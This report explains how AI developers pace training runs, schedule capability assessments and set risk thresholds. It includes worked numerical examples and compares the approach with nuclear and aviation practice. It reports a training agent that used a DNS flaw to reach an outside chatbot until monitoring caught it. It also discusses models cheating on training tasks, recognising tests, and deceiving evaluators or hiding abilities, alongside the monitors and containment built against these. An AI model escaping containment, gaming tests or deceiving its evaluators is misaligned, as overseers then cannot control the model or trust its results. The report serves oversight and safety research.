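In the example, however, even the largest pilot is smaller than the model the developer already has. Pilots of that size can show that a new training method encourages cheating, but they can't show abilities that appear only beyond the present frontier. To find those, the developer also needs to test checkpoints of the main run between 2 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, which it can do with almost no extra training.

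In August 2026, OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it trained and evaluated models at smaller scale, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It wanted to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models were aligned, meaning that they act as their developers intend and accept human oversight.

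### How well small models predict large ones

Developers can forecast one quantity quite well. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and perplexity expresses the same thing on a different scale. There is a floor that no model can get below, and the excess above it tends to shrink by a steady proportion each time computing power grows tenfold. Suppose the excess is 0.50 for a pilot trained with 10²³ operations and 0.40 for one trained with 10²⁴. Each tenfold step multiplies it by 0.8, so the forecast for 10²⁶ is:

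0.50 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.26

The developer needs to know whether the model can break into a power station's network, but can't tell this from the model's loss. Skills can seem to jump even when the underlying improvement is smooth. If an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, a small pilot model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time completes 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, of its attempts. A larger model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes 35 per cent. Scoring each step separately would show the trend much earlier, but only for attacks whose steps the testers already know.

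Some abilities may also appear quickly as computing power grows. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes that in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its instructions, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. It concludes that an increase of threefold or less could conceivably change a model's risks. The developer in the example plans a fivefold increase, so it can't rule out a new dangerous ability just because its current model is safe.

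Experienced forecasters have also guessed too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, published predictions about AI progress for the year. A month later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the predictions on software engineering already seemed much too conservative. This is one person's record, but underestimating is dangerous because a developer that made the same error would have prepared too little security.

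Forecasting how a model will behave is harder still. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. Cotra considers it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. A small model's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about how a large one will behave. A forecast of high risk is a good reason to prepare, but tests are still needed when the forecast is low.

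### During the run

Checkpoints let testers begin while the developer can still change the model. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* records that, before launching GPT-4o, the company gave more than 100 outside red-teamers access to copies from different stages of training over several months. But early copies can mislead testers. A model fresh from pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns from text, may contain the knowledge for a dangerous task but continue the question instead of answering it. Testers should first train a copy briefly to follow instructions, or they'll record the model as unable to do something it will be able to do after later training.

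Reinforcement learning needs closer attention because the model is now learning to act, often with tools. Since August 2026, OpenAI has required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is enough to make it a likely target for cuts if no rule requires it.

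OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, gives early guidelines for safety documentation. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, but OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration.

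According to 卜's Chinese-language report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, the developer reviews its data, improves the graders that score the model's work, and fixes tasks that a model could pass by cheating. It also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in them. For containment, the developer secures each layer of the sandbox (the closed environment where the model works), continually attacks those layers to find holes, and keeps tamper-proof records of what agents do. For monitoring, it sets a deadline for responding to high-priority alerts, and the affected run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an alert in time.

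The guidelines also cover who reviews the documentation:

- Another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond to it.
- The reviewers include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each has a veto over the run.
- Senior staff responsible for the run answer for the safety argument in their performance reviews.
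- The developer has a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new finding, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument.

OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace what a misaligned model has been used for, such as generating data or grading other models, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). The model's output may already have influenced another model, and stopping the original run would not undo that influence.

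The dissenting report and the separate vetoes make it harder for one executive to push a run through. But all the named reviewers work for the company that has paid for the run, and the vetoes help only if senior staff are willing to use them. The guidelines are OpenAI's own standards, and it was still putting them into practice when it published them.

### From research to internal use

On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards for the whole path to release. OpenAI divides the path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, 日本時事新聞 reports.

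During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and gives three reasons for being strict at this stage. The models have not finished their safety training, experiments can be much larger than ordinary use (one used 10,000 agents on a famous fluid-flow problem), and the agents take huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually.

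Containment has failed again since the July incident. On September 20, an agent in training used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, which is good evidence for having more than one kind of safeguard.

OpenAI calls internal deployment a major change in risk, because the model leaves the sandbox and can reach the internet, staff messages and the company's source code. Before internal deployment, testers check for specific failures, such as bypassing security restrictions, and replay records of past coding work to see how the new model would behave. External deployment adds many more users, some of them hostile, so OpenAI runs more safety tests and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. It also reviews the alerts from internal use, since a model that tried to send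 out confidential data at the company might do the same when a customer uses it.

The checks before internal use go beyond the commitments OpenAI has made to meet its legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires risk assessments for models the company releases, but for internal models only in some cases.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it internally for research meant to make future models more capable. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) describes the wait as experimental. Amodei's reason, quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, is that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately improving the next and gives human researchers more time to study it.

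The concern behind the wait is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human guidance. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had recently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so the estimate is hard for outsiders to check.

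The 14-day wait is useful mainly because it guarantees time for testing before one of the riskiest internal uses begins. But it covers only capabilities research, so staff could use the model for other work from the first day. The wait starts after training, so it is unclear whether the rule covers a checkpoint that researchers use while training continues. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier. Amodei refers to a period of 60 days or more and admits that 14 days is much shorter. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement among five proposed principles for legislation, but for now the wait is a voluntary step by one company.

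### How much can change between assessments

METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The growth between two assessments is then:

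growth = 2^(gap ÷ doubling time)

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6 ÷ 3.6), or about 3.2, over a six-month gap between assessments. The best public models reach about 27 hours, which would grow to about 86 hours, more than two working weeks. A safety argument based on the 27-hour figure could be badly out of date by the second assessment.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which has changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at about 196 days over the whole period studied and 131 days for models since 2023.

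| Doubling time | Growth in 2 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.2 times | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| 131 days | 1.4 times | 2.6 times | 6.9 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.5 times | 3.2 times | 10.1 times |

Testing once a year, the minimum that Barrett and colleagues suggested in January 2025, now allows the horizon to grow about tenfold between assessments, so developers have to rely mostly on the milestones in the same advice. A developer can also set the interval by how much growth it is willing to accept. To keep the horizon from growing by more than half between assessments, it should test about every 2.1 months (3.6 × log₂ 1.5). By the same formula, the horizon grows by about 9 per cent in Anthropic's 14 days and about 46 per cent in 60.

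These figures describe successive models from across the industry. A model does not become three times as capable in six months if its developer leaves it unchanged, and a single training run can produce a model well ahead of the trend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker on tasks where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models' ability to help with biological weapons may follow a different trend, so the 3.6-month figure is a better guide to how often a developer should test than to what the tests will find.

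### Time, computing power or measured ability

A fixed schedule is the easiest trigger for an outsider to check, but it ignores how much a model has changed. OpenAI's commitments under EU rules partly correct for this. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company considers whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and it must revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk.

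Computing power is more useful for assessing risk during a training run than before it. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's 2023 promise to evaluate its frontier models at every doubling of effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as if they were extra computing power. If algorithms don't change, the run from 2 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations would need tests at 4 × 10²⁵, at 8 × 10²⁵ and at the end. If better algorithms make the new run twice as efficient, it is equivalent to 2 × 10²⁶ operations under the old method, and the developer needs one more test. The rule is harder to audit than a simple count of operations because estimating efficiency takes judgment. Like the legal compute thresholds, it also misses gains from new tools.

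Measured ability is the most direct indicator of risk, but running every dangerous-ability test every day would be slow and expensive. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, starts with low-cost tests of general ability and adds tests for specific hazards only when a model does well enough. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed in late November 2026 using perplexity, along with other tests, to judge when a model reaches an agreed threshold. Perplexity is easy to measure and fairly easy to forecast. On its own it would be a poor trigger after pretraining, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

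The safest choice is to use all of these triggers. The developer in the example could run quick automated tests every day and a full assessment after two months, a doubling of effective compute or an unexpected jump in a score, whichever comes first. Suppose reinforcement learning adds only 5 per cent to the compute total but raises the model's score on a hacking test from 30 to 45 per cent in three weeks. The jump in the score would trigger a full assessment before either the time or compute limit was reached. New tools, wider access and security incidents should also prompt one, even if the model has not changed.

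## Setting the level of risk that is unacceptable

An assessment is of little use unless the developer has decided beforehand which results would make it stop. Otherwise, the developer will decide when it already has an expensive model and a launch date is approaching. Barrett and colleagues therefore advise developers, under the AI RMF's risk tolerance subcategory (Map 1.5), to set policies on unacceptable-risk thresholds for both development and deployment. The policies should rule out any substantial probability of a significant, severe or catastrophic outcome that the developer has not adequately mitigated. The thresholds can use numbers, descriptions or both, and should reflect what society broadly regards as unacceptable as well as what the company is willing to risk.

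This voluntary advice leaves the developer to decide how large a "substantial" probability is. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to work it out, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

### From a harm to a limit that testers can check

Together with Barrett and colleagues' advice on margins, the method comes to six steps:

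1. Choose the harms, and record the reason for leaving out any known risk.
2. Describe the paths to each harm, from what the model can do to who gets hurt.
3. State how much of each harm is tolerable, as a probability over a period of time.
4. Translate that level into something testers can measure.
5. Add a safety margin.
6. Decide in advance what to do when a model reaches the limit.

A path has to be specific enough for someone to estimate each step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of criminals who attack small businesses with ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. AI can collect staff email addresses, write the malicious software and compose convincing messages. This could make attacks more frequent and more successful, so the developer has to estimate both effects.

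Because nobody can describe every path to harm, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends starting with a limited number of scenarios and setting a stricter threshold the fewer scenarios it covers. For example, if a developer thinks its scenarios account for about half of the total risk, the risk from those scenarios should be no more than half of the total that is tolerable.

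Campos and colleagues prefer to define the tolerable level of risk with figures for both probability and severity, such as a chance below 1 per cent a year of more than $500 million in damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe an event and attach a probability to it. One of their examples allows up to a 10 per cent chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, which, taken literally, would permit about one such event every decade. The example is only an illustration, but writing the number down lets readers see what it permits and object.

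To make the level measurable, Campos and colleagues pair two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the model is, usually by its score on a capability test. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example by how many times a month users bypass them. In a fictional example, once a model scores 60 per cent on the Cybench hacking tasks, the developer needs the third level on a security scale to keep the risk of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent a year. Choosing any two of the risk tolerance, the capability level and the required safeguards determines the third. Few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so in practice developers mostly have to limit capability.

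A developer can also set a total level of risk it will tolerate and divide that total among different risks. A company that specialises in coding might allow more risk from cyberattacks and less from biological weapons. This approach is sensible when the risks involve the same type of harm, but comparing different types requires the company to decide how many dollars of damage are as bad as one death.

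Campos and colleagues say development must go on hold if the safeguards fall short of the required level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) is more flexible, recommending that some thresholds trigger a halt and others trigger more risk management. Either approach can work if the developer writes down which response goes with which threshold before testing begins. In June 2025, members of the same Berkeley team wrote that models had started to approach established thresholds and that "we must learn how to say no to future AI releases" (Newman, Raman and colleagues, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*).

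### Risk thresholds, capability thresholds and red lines

Developers can set a limit on the risk itself (a risk threshold) or on what the model can do (a capability threshold). They can also set a qualitative red line, which describes an unacceptable outcome or capability without a number.

| Type | Illustrative example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | The model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people | Refers to the harm itself, so people can debate whether the level is right | Nobody can measure it directly |
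| Capability threshold | Novices using the model produce a workable attack plan 30 per cent of the time | Testers can check it before release | Ignores how many people would try and how good the defences are |
| Qualitative red line | The model can copy itself to outside computers without permission | Easy to understand, with no probability to estimate | People may disagree about whether a model has crossed it |

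Koessler and colleagues argue that developers should use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a model. A capability threshold on its own is somewhat arbitrary. If a company says it will stop at 60 per cent on a hacking test, an outsider can reasonably ask why it did not choose 40 or 80, and the answer has to refer to harm. But if the company estimated the risk directly for each decision, it would rely on guesses that it could adjust under pressure more easily than a test score fixed beforehand. Koessler and colleagues add that risk thresholds should influence decisions more directly if risk estimates become more reliable.

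This is a good division of labour, but the risk can change while the model's abilities stay the same, for example because more criminals start using AI or someone builds better tools around an old model. Campos and colleagues therefore also want developers to monitor such outside changes. A developer that follows Koessler and colleagues should recalculate its capability thresholds after any large change of this kind.

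*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces red lines to humanitarian law and arms control, where treaties prohibit chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines outright. Raman and colleagues similarly say that no benefit can justify intolerable AI risks. An outright ban suits deliberate conduct, since a developer can refuse to build a weapon, but it is harder to apply to risks that come with useful abilities. For instance, the G7 code of conduct that Barrett and colleagues quote says organisations should not develop systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", which still leaves open what counts as "substantial".

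Barrett and colleagues' own example of a red line is more precise. It would stop a developer from building AI agents that can cause physical or psychological harm, for instance through advanced deception, and that have a substantial chance of disregarding human intentions in ways nobody can yet adequately prevent or detect. A developer could test for the deceptive ability but would still need to define "substantial chance" as a number.

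### A worked derivation

The following figures are illustrative and don't describe any real model or threat. Suppose a developer decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. It estimates that people attempt such an attack 5 times a year, nearly always without success. For small probabilities:

added yearly risk ≈ attempts per year × rise in the chance of success per attempt

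The rise per attempt can therefore be at most 0.0001 ÷ 5 = 0.00002, or 0.002 percentage points. A tenfold safety margin lowers this limit to 0.0002 percentage points, or 2 in a million.

Testers can't check this limit directly. To be 95 per cent confident that a success rate is below 2 in 100,000, they would need about 150,000 trials with no successes, and they can't carry out real attacks. They have to split the attack into stages and test the ones where the model might help.

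Say an attack has four stages, and an unaided novice who reaches each stage has the following chance of completing it: 20 per cent for planning, 2 per cent for obtaining materials, 1 per cent for production and 10 per cent for delivery. The chance of completing all four is:

0.2 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000004, or 4 in a million

Without a margin, the limit allows a rise of 20 in a million, to 24 in a million, or six times the unaided chance. A model would reach that limit by tripling success at planning and doubling success at production. With the margin, the limit allows a rise of only 2 in a million, to 6 in a million, or 1.5 times the unaided chance. A model would reach that just by raising planning success from 20 to 30 per cent.

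The developer's capability threshold is therefore that novices using the model must produce a workable plan less than 30 per cent of the time, provided the model helps with nothing else. A large but feasible trial, with about 300 people using the model and 300 without it, would usually detect a rise from 20 to 30 per cent.

The number of attempts is probably the least reliable figure, because plotters keep their plans secret and many failed attempts are never discovered. The table shows how much the answer depends on this number.

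| Attempts a year | Largest rise per attempt, no margin | Largest rise per attempt, tenfold margin | Planning threshold with the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 percentage points | 0.001 percentage points | 70 per cent |
| 5 | 0.002 percentage points | 0.0002 percentage points | 30 per cent |
| 10 | 0.001 percentage points | 0.0001 percentage points | 25 per cent |
| 50 | 0.0002 percentage points | 0.00002 percentage points | 21 per cent |

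Assuming 50 attempts a year instead of 1 makes the limit 50 times stricter for the same model. At 1 attempt a year, the developer could release a model that more than triples novices' success at planning. At 50, it would have to stop if the model added one percentage point, which is too small for most studies to detect. A developer that wanted to release a model could therefore justify doing so by assuming a low number of attempts. Anyone reviewing a threshold should ask how many attempts the developer assumed and what evidence supports that number.

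The model may also attract more attackers. If it doubled the attempts from 5 to 10 without making any of them more likely to succeed, the 5 extra attempts would add 5 × 0.000004 = 0.00002 to the yearly risk, a fifth of the tolerance. The largest permitted rise per attempt, before any margin, would then fall from 0.002 to 0.0008 percentage points.

The calculation also assumes that help with planning has no effect on later stages, although a better plan might make production easier. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by Krystal Jackson, Deepika Raman and others, proposes using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, and includes a case study on phishing. In these networks, the chance of completing one step can depend on earlier steps, and new evidence, such as a test result or a reported attack, updates the estimates. However, according to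 *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, large networks are hard to compute, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated figures for them. A network would handle dependence between stages much better than the multiplication above, but it would still require an estimate of how many people try.

### How much margin to leave

Barrett and colleagues recommend a buffer between the worst plausible failure and the threshold, especially for frontier models, because these may have undiscovered properties. The EU Code requires its signatories to leave such a buffer for similar reasons. Neither source specifies how large the buffer should be.

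Raman and colleagues consider nearly all current safeguards unreliable, since users can get round them with clever prompts or remove them by further training. Some thresholds should therefore apply to the model as if it had no safeguards. This matters most for open-weight models, for which they suggest setting the threshold about halfway between a novice's abilities and an expert's.

They also suggest two ways to treat statistical uncertainty. A developer can compare the threshold with either its average estimate or the upper end of the confidence interval. Using the upper end is much safer. Suppose the threshold on a test is 60 per cent and a model gets 52 of 100 questions right. The average is below the threshold, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 42 to 62 per cent, so the result doesn't rule out a breach. If the model gets 520 of 1,000 right, the interval narrows to about 49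 to 55 per cent, and the developer can be reasonably confident that the model is below the threshold. Using the upper end also gives the developer a reason to run larger tests, because small ones leave wide intervals that count against the model.

However, a statistical interval accounts only for sampling error. The margin also has to cover errors from testers failing to bring out what the model can do, or from a test measuring the wrong skill.

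Developers can also be too cautious. The worked example multiplies five estimates, one for the number of attempts and one for each of the four stages. If analysts tripled each estimate to be cautious, the estimated risk would be 3⁵, or 243, times as high. Adding a tenfold margin would make it 2,430 times as high. A limit that strict would stop harmless models, and staff would soon look for ways around it. It is better to use honest estimates with ranges and add one visible margin at the end.

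### Recommendations for eight kinds of risk

Raman and colleagues, from the Berkeley centre that published the Berkeley Profile, recommend thresholds for eight kinds of risk. Five also appear in many company policies: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human oversight, manipulation and deception. The other three are toxic content, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. Raman and colleagues describe their recommendations, which have no legal force, as a starting point. They apply their approach in detail to three cases.

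The first is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a model becomes an intolerable risk if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than sources such as the internet and technical manuals. To show what "substantially" could mean, they give figures that apply to any stage of an attack. A model crosses the threshold if it does any of the following:

- raises the chance that the attacker succeeds by at least 25 percentage points;
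- raises the rated accuracy, completeness or similar quality of an attack plan by at least 25 percentage points;
- takes a novice halfway to expert level on some other measure, if that is a rise of at least 10 percentage points.

On the last measure, if novices score 20 per cent and experts score 80, the threshold is the halfway point, 50. If novices score 60 and experts score 70, the halfway point is only 5 points above the novices' score, which is too small a rise to count.

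Testers can use these figures now, which is a great advantage. However, the figures don't come from a stated tolerance for deaths, and the worked example shows why that matters. A 25-point rise in planning alone, from 20 to 45 per cent, would add 0.0005 percentage points to the chance of a successful attack. That is a quarter of the limit without a margin, but two and a half times the limit with one. If a model added 24 points at every stage, just below the threshold each time, the chance of completing the whole attack would rise from 4 in a million to about 1 in 100. With 5 attempts a year, the added risk would be nearly 5 per cent a year, almost 500 times the tolerance. Raman and colleagues say that evaluators should consider how abilities interact, but their numerical rule applies to one stage at a time. A developer that adopts it should add a limit for the attack as a whole.

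The second case is evaluation deception, in which a model misleads the people testing it. Raman and colleagues say with high confidence that a model must not be able to deceive its evaluators substantially and persistently about its abilities or safety. Nobody can yet detect such deception reliably, so they suggest measuring whether the model can tell a test from real use, which the deception requires. They propose treating a model as an intolerable risk if it is right at least 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, unless there is strong evidence of alignment. If a model in training reaches that level, the developer should stop scaling it up.

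They are much less confident about this figure, because a model could hide its awareness by answering at random, which would score 50 per cent. A low score is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a high score is still a real warning. The test is worth running often during training, since an early version may reveal awareness that a later version has learned to hide.

Misinformation, the third case, needs a different response, and halting development would seldom be the right one. Raman and colleagues use the term for false information that nobody intended to spread, such as a model's mistaken advice about vaccines during a pandemic. Their threshold is immediate, severe harm that could get worse if the information spread faster. The harm from a false statement depends mostly on where people use the model. A mistake about house plants matters less than one about a diagnosis, and false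 statements are no problem in a novel. They therefore recommend setting limits for each area of use, and barring a model from sensitive areas when both its uncertainty and the estimated risk are high.

Anyone who borrows a risk limit from another field should check the original source. Raman and colleagues mention a US standard for emergency-use injectors, describing it both as 99.99 per cent reliability and as a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure. But 99.99 per cent reliability means a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, which is ten times higher.

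Some of their other thresholds would be hard for any developer to apply alone. The threshold for socioeconomic disruption is a system that can displace so many jobs that, without measures such as a basic income, large groups become impoverished with no means to subsist. Whether a model meets this threshold depends on what governments do after its release, so developers can't determine it by testing the model. The threshold describes an outcome to avoid, but it belongs in public policy more than in a company's release criteria.

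Raman and colleagues also warn against setting thresholds so low that any detectable effect counts as intolerable, because a developer would then have a reason to run insensitive tests. They would rather developers look for small effects and treat them as a signal to investigate further.

### Comparisons with nuclear power and aviation

Other industries have had numerical risk limits for decades. Behrens and Özcan argue in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that AI developers should draw on this experience instead of starting afresh. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, a principle called ALARP.

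The upper limit happens to equal the tolerance in the worked example, but the nuclear limit that Koessler and colleagues cite is for the risk of death to a member of the public, while the example concerns an event that kills 1,000 people. A better comparison is with the separate limits that some industries set for accidents on that scale, which Koessler and colleagues also collect.

Risk limits set per power station also don't transfer easily to AI models. A power station is in one place and mainly threatens the people around it, so a limit per plant makes sense. A model can run as thousands of copies, and an attacker can use it against people anywhere. If 30 frontier models each added 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, together they would add about 1 in 330.

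Engineers can also calculate a reactor's risk in a way that AI developers can't yet match. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a nuclear accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined them. Jackson and colleagues explain that this method assumes engineers can identify most of the ways a system might fail. Frontier models operate in open-ended settings, can fail in ways that hide the error, and face attackers who adapt to defences.

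Aviation has an even stricter limit. US rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to once in 114,155 years of continuous flying. Regulators can hold manufacturers to such a limit because aircraft parts behave predictably and the industry has a long record of flights and accidents. AI developers don't have that predictability or record, so a developer that claimed the same precision would be misleading people.

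The nuclear system's use of two limits is probably more useful to AI developers than the specific numbers. With a single threshold of 1 in 10,000, a developer that estimates its risk at 0.9 in 10,000 has no reason to reduce it. With a second limit at 1 in a million, the developer would have to keep reducing the risk wherever reasonably practicable, so it would gain less from arguing that its estimate is just below the upper limit.

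### When the numbers are guesses

The most obvious objection to risk thresholds is that nobody knows the probabilities. Estimates are very wide even for better-studied dangers. Raman and colleagues cite a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that estimated accidental laboratory releases could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, and other experts still contested its assumptions. There is less evidence for AI, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what state-of-the-art risk modelling is. Ziosi and colleagues add that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision, because a single figure hides the uncertainty.

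These criticisms are correct, but they also apply to capability thresholds. A company that decides to stop at 60 per cent on a hacking test has implicitly guessed that the risk below that score is tolerable, without showing that guess to anyone. If the estimate is written down, a biologist can dispute the production figure and a police analyst the number of attempts.

Raman and colleagues ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. They reason that the harm could be devastating, and that developers who wait for reliable data may get it only from a disaster. This is a strong argument for having a threshold, but not for choosing any particular one. With a rough estimate, a developer can judge that a risk is nearer 1 in 100 than 1 in 10,000, but can't distinguish 0.9 in 10,000 from 1.1 in 10,000, so it shouldn't release a model just because its estimate is slightly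 below the limit.

### Baselines that move

The tolerance in the worked example is for added (or marginal) risk, meaning the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline. Comparing a model with what people can already do is reasonable, since withholding information that is already widely available prevents no attacks. But the result depends on the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use very different baselines, including human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models.

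If the baseline moves with each release, the total risk can keep rising while every model passes. For example, if each new model may add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk compared with the one before, ten releases can add 1 in 1,000 without any of them breaking the rule. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. It is worse when companies compare themselves with each other, because they can all use one company's careless release to justify their own. California's rule against counting a rival's chatbot as a public source prevents part of this.

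European transport regulation has a related principle, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, that a new system must be no riskier than the existing state of the art. This works for railways because people already accept the existing level of risk, but it would work badly for AI if current models were already too dangerous.

Raman and colleagues recommend comparing a model with other models and with standard sources such as the internet. They are strictest about open-weight models, for which they call comparison with the developer's previous release "a slippery slope". A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but published weights stay available, so each release permanently raises the baseline for the next.

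A baseline with a fixed date, such as the information available before a certain year, would stop the drift. But after several years, using it would mean counting risks that exist with or without a new model as risks the model adds. A developer can deal with this by reporting both the risk its model adds today and the total increase since the fixed date, and could set a limit on each. In the example, with a total limit of 5 in 10,000, the developer would have to make a decision after the fifth release, even though every model had met the limit of 1 in 10,000.

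### Who sets the limit

NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, which makes sense when a company is risking only its own money. But most victims of a mass-casualty attack would have had no say in how much risk to accept and may never have used the model, while the developer would have earned the revenue. A company that sets this limit alone therefore has an obvious reason to set it high.

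Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds. Campos and colleagues agree, noting that the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the limit for aircraft failures. In a survey that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51 and 78 per cent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds, and almost 97 per cent thought it was technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately after a breach.

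Another reason to involve regulators, even if every company is conscientious, is that no single developer can divide the acceptable risk among all developers. If society would accept a total added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and ten developers each used the whole allowance, the total would be about 1 in 1,000. A regulator could, for instance, limit each of the ten to 1 in 100,000, or hold part of the allowance back for new companies.

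The EU and the American states have so far let developers set their own numerical limits on risk. When Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025, no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance of the kind they describe, and companies had mostly adopted capability thresholds instead. Until a regulator sets a limit, they want each developer to state its own, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

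Publishing the tolerance allows other people to check it, though it doesn't make the tolerance legitimate. A company that said it would tolerate a 1 in 100 chance per year of an attack killing 1,000 people would have to defend that number to its customers, insurers and the press. If it published only a score on a hacking test, few of them could tell how much risk it had accepted on their behalf.

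## What developers' own thresholds say and what happened when models crossed them

Frontier developers have mostly published capability thresholds instead of risk tolerances. The thresholds appear in documents often called frontier safety frameworks, which list the abilities a company tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

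These documents began as voluntary promises, and many still are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, is separate from the framework the company uses to comply with SB 53, so breaking a promise in the policy would not in itself break that law.

### The most severe level in six frameworks

The table compares the most severe level in each framework, or a typical level where the company doesn't rank them. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its framework, which took effect on July 8, 2026 and that Anthropic still listed as current on December 2. OpenAI's comes from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which it published in April 2025 and used for its ratings in September 2026. The wording for the other four companies dates from 2025, and their frameworks may have newer versions.

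| Company | Ability at this level | How the company measures it | Required response | Training or only release? | What changes if rivals go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Its own judgement of the pace, compared with earlier model generations | Planned work on security, monitoring and alignment; a published risk report | Both, but it must delay only in certain situations | It must delay only if it is clearly ahead, or if all such rivals have strong safeguards |
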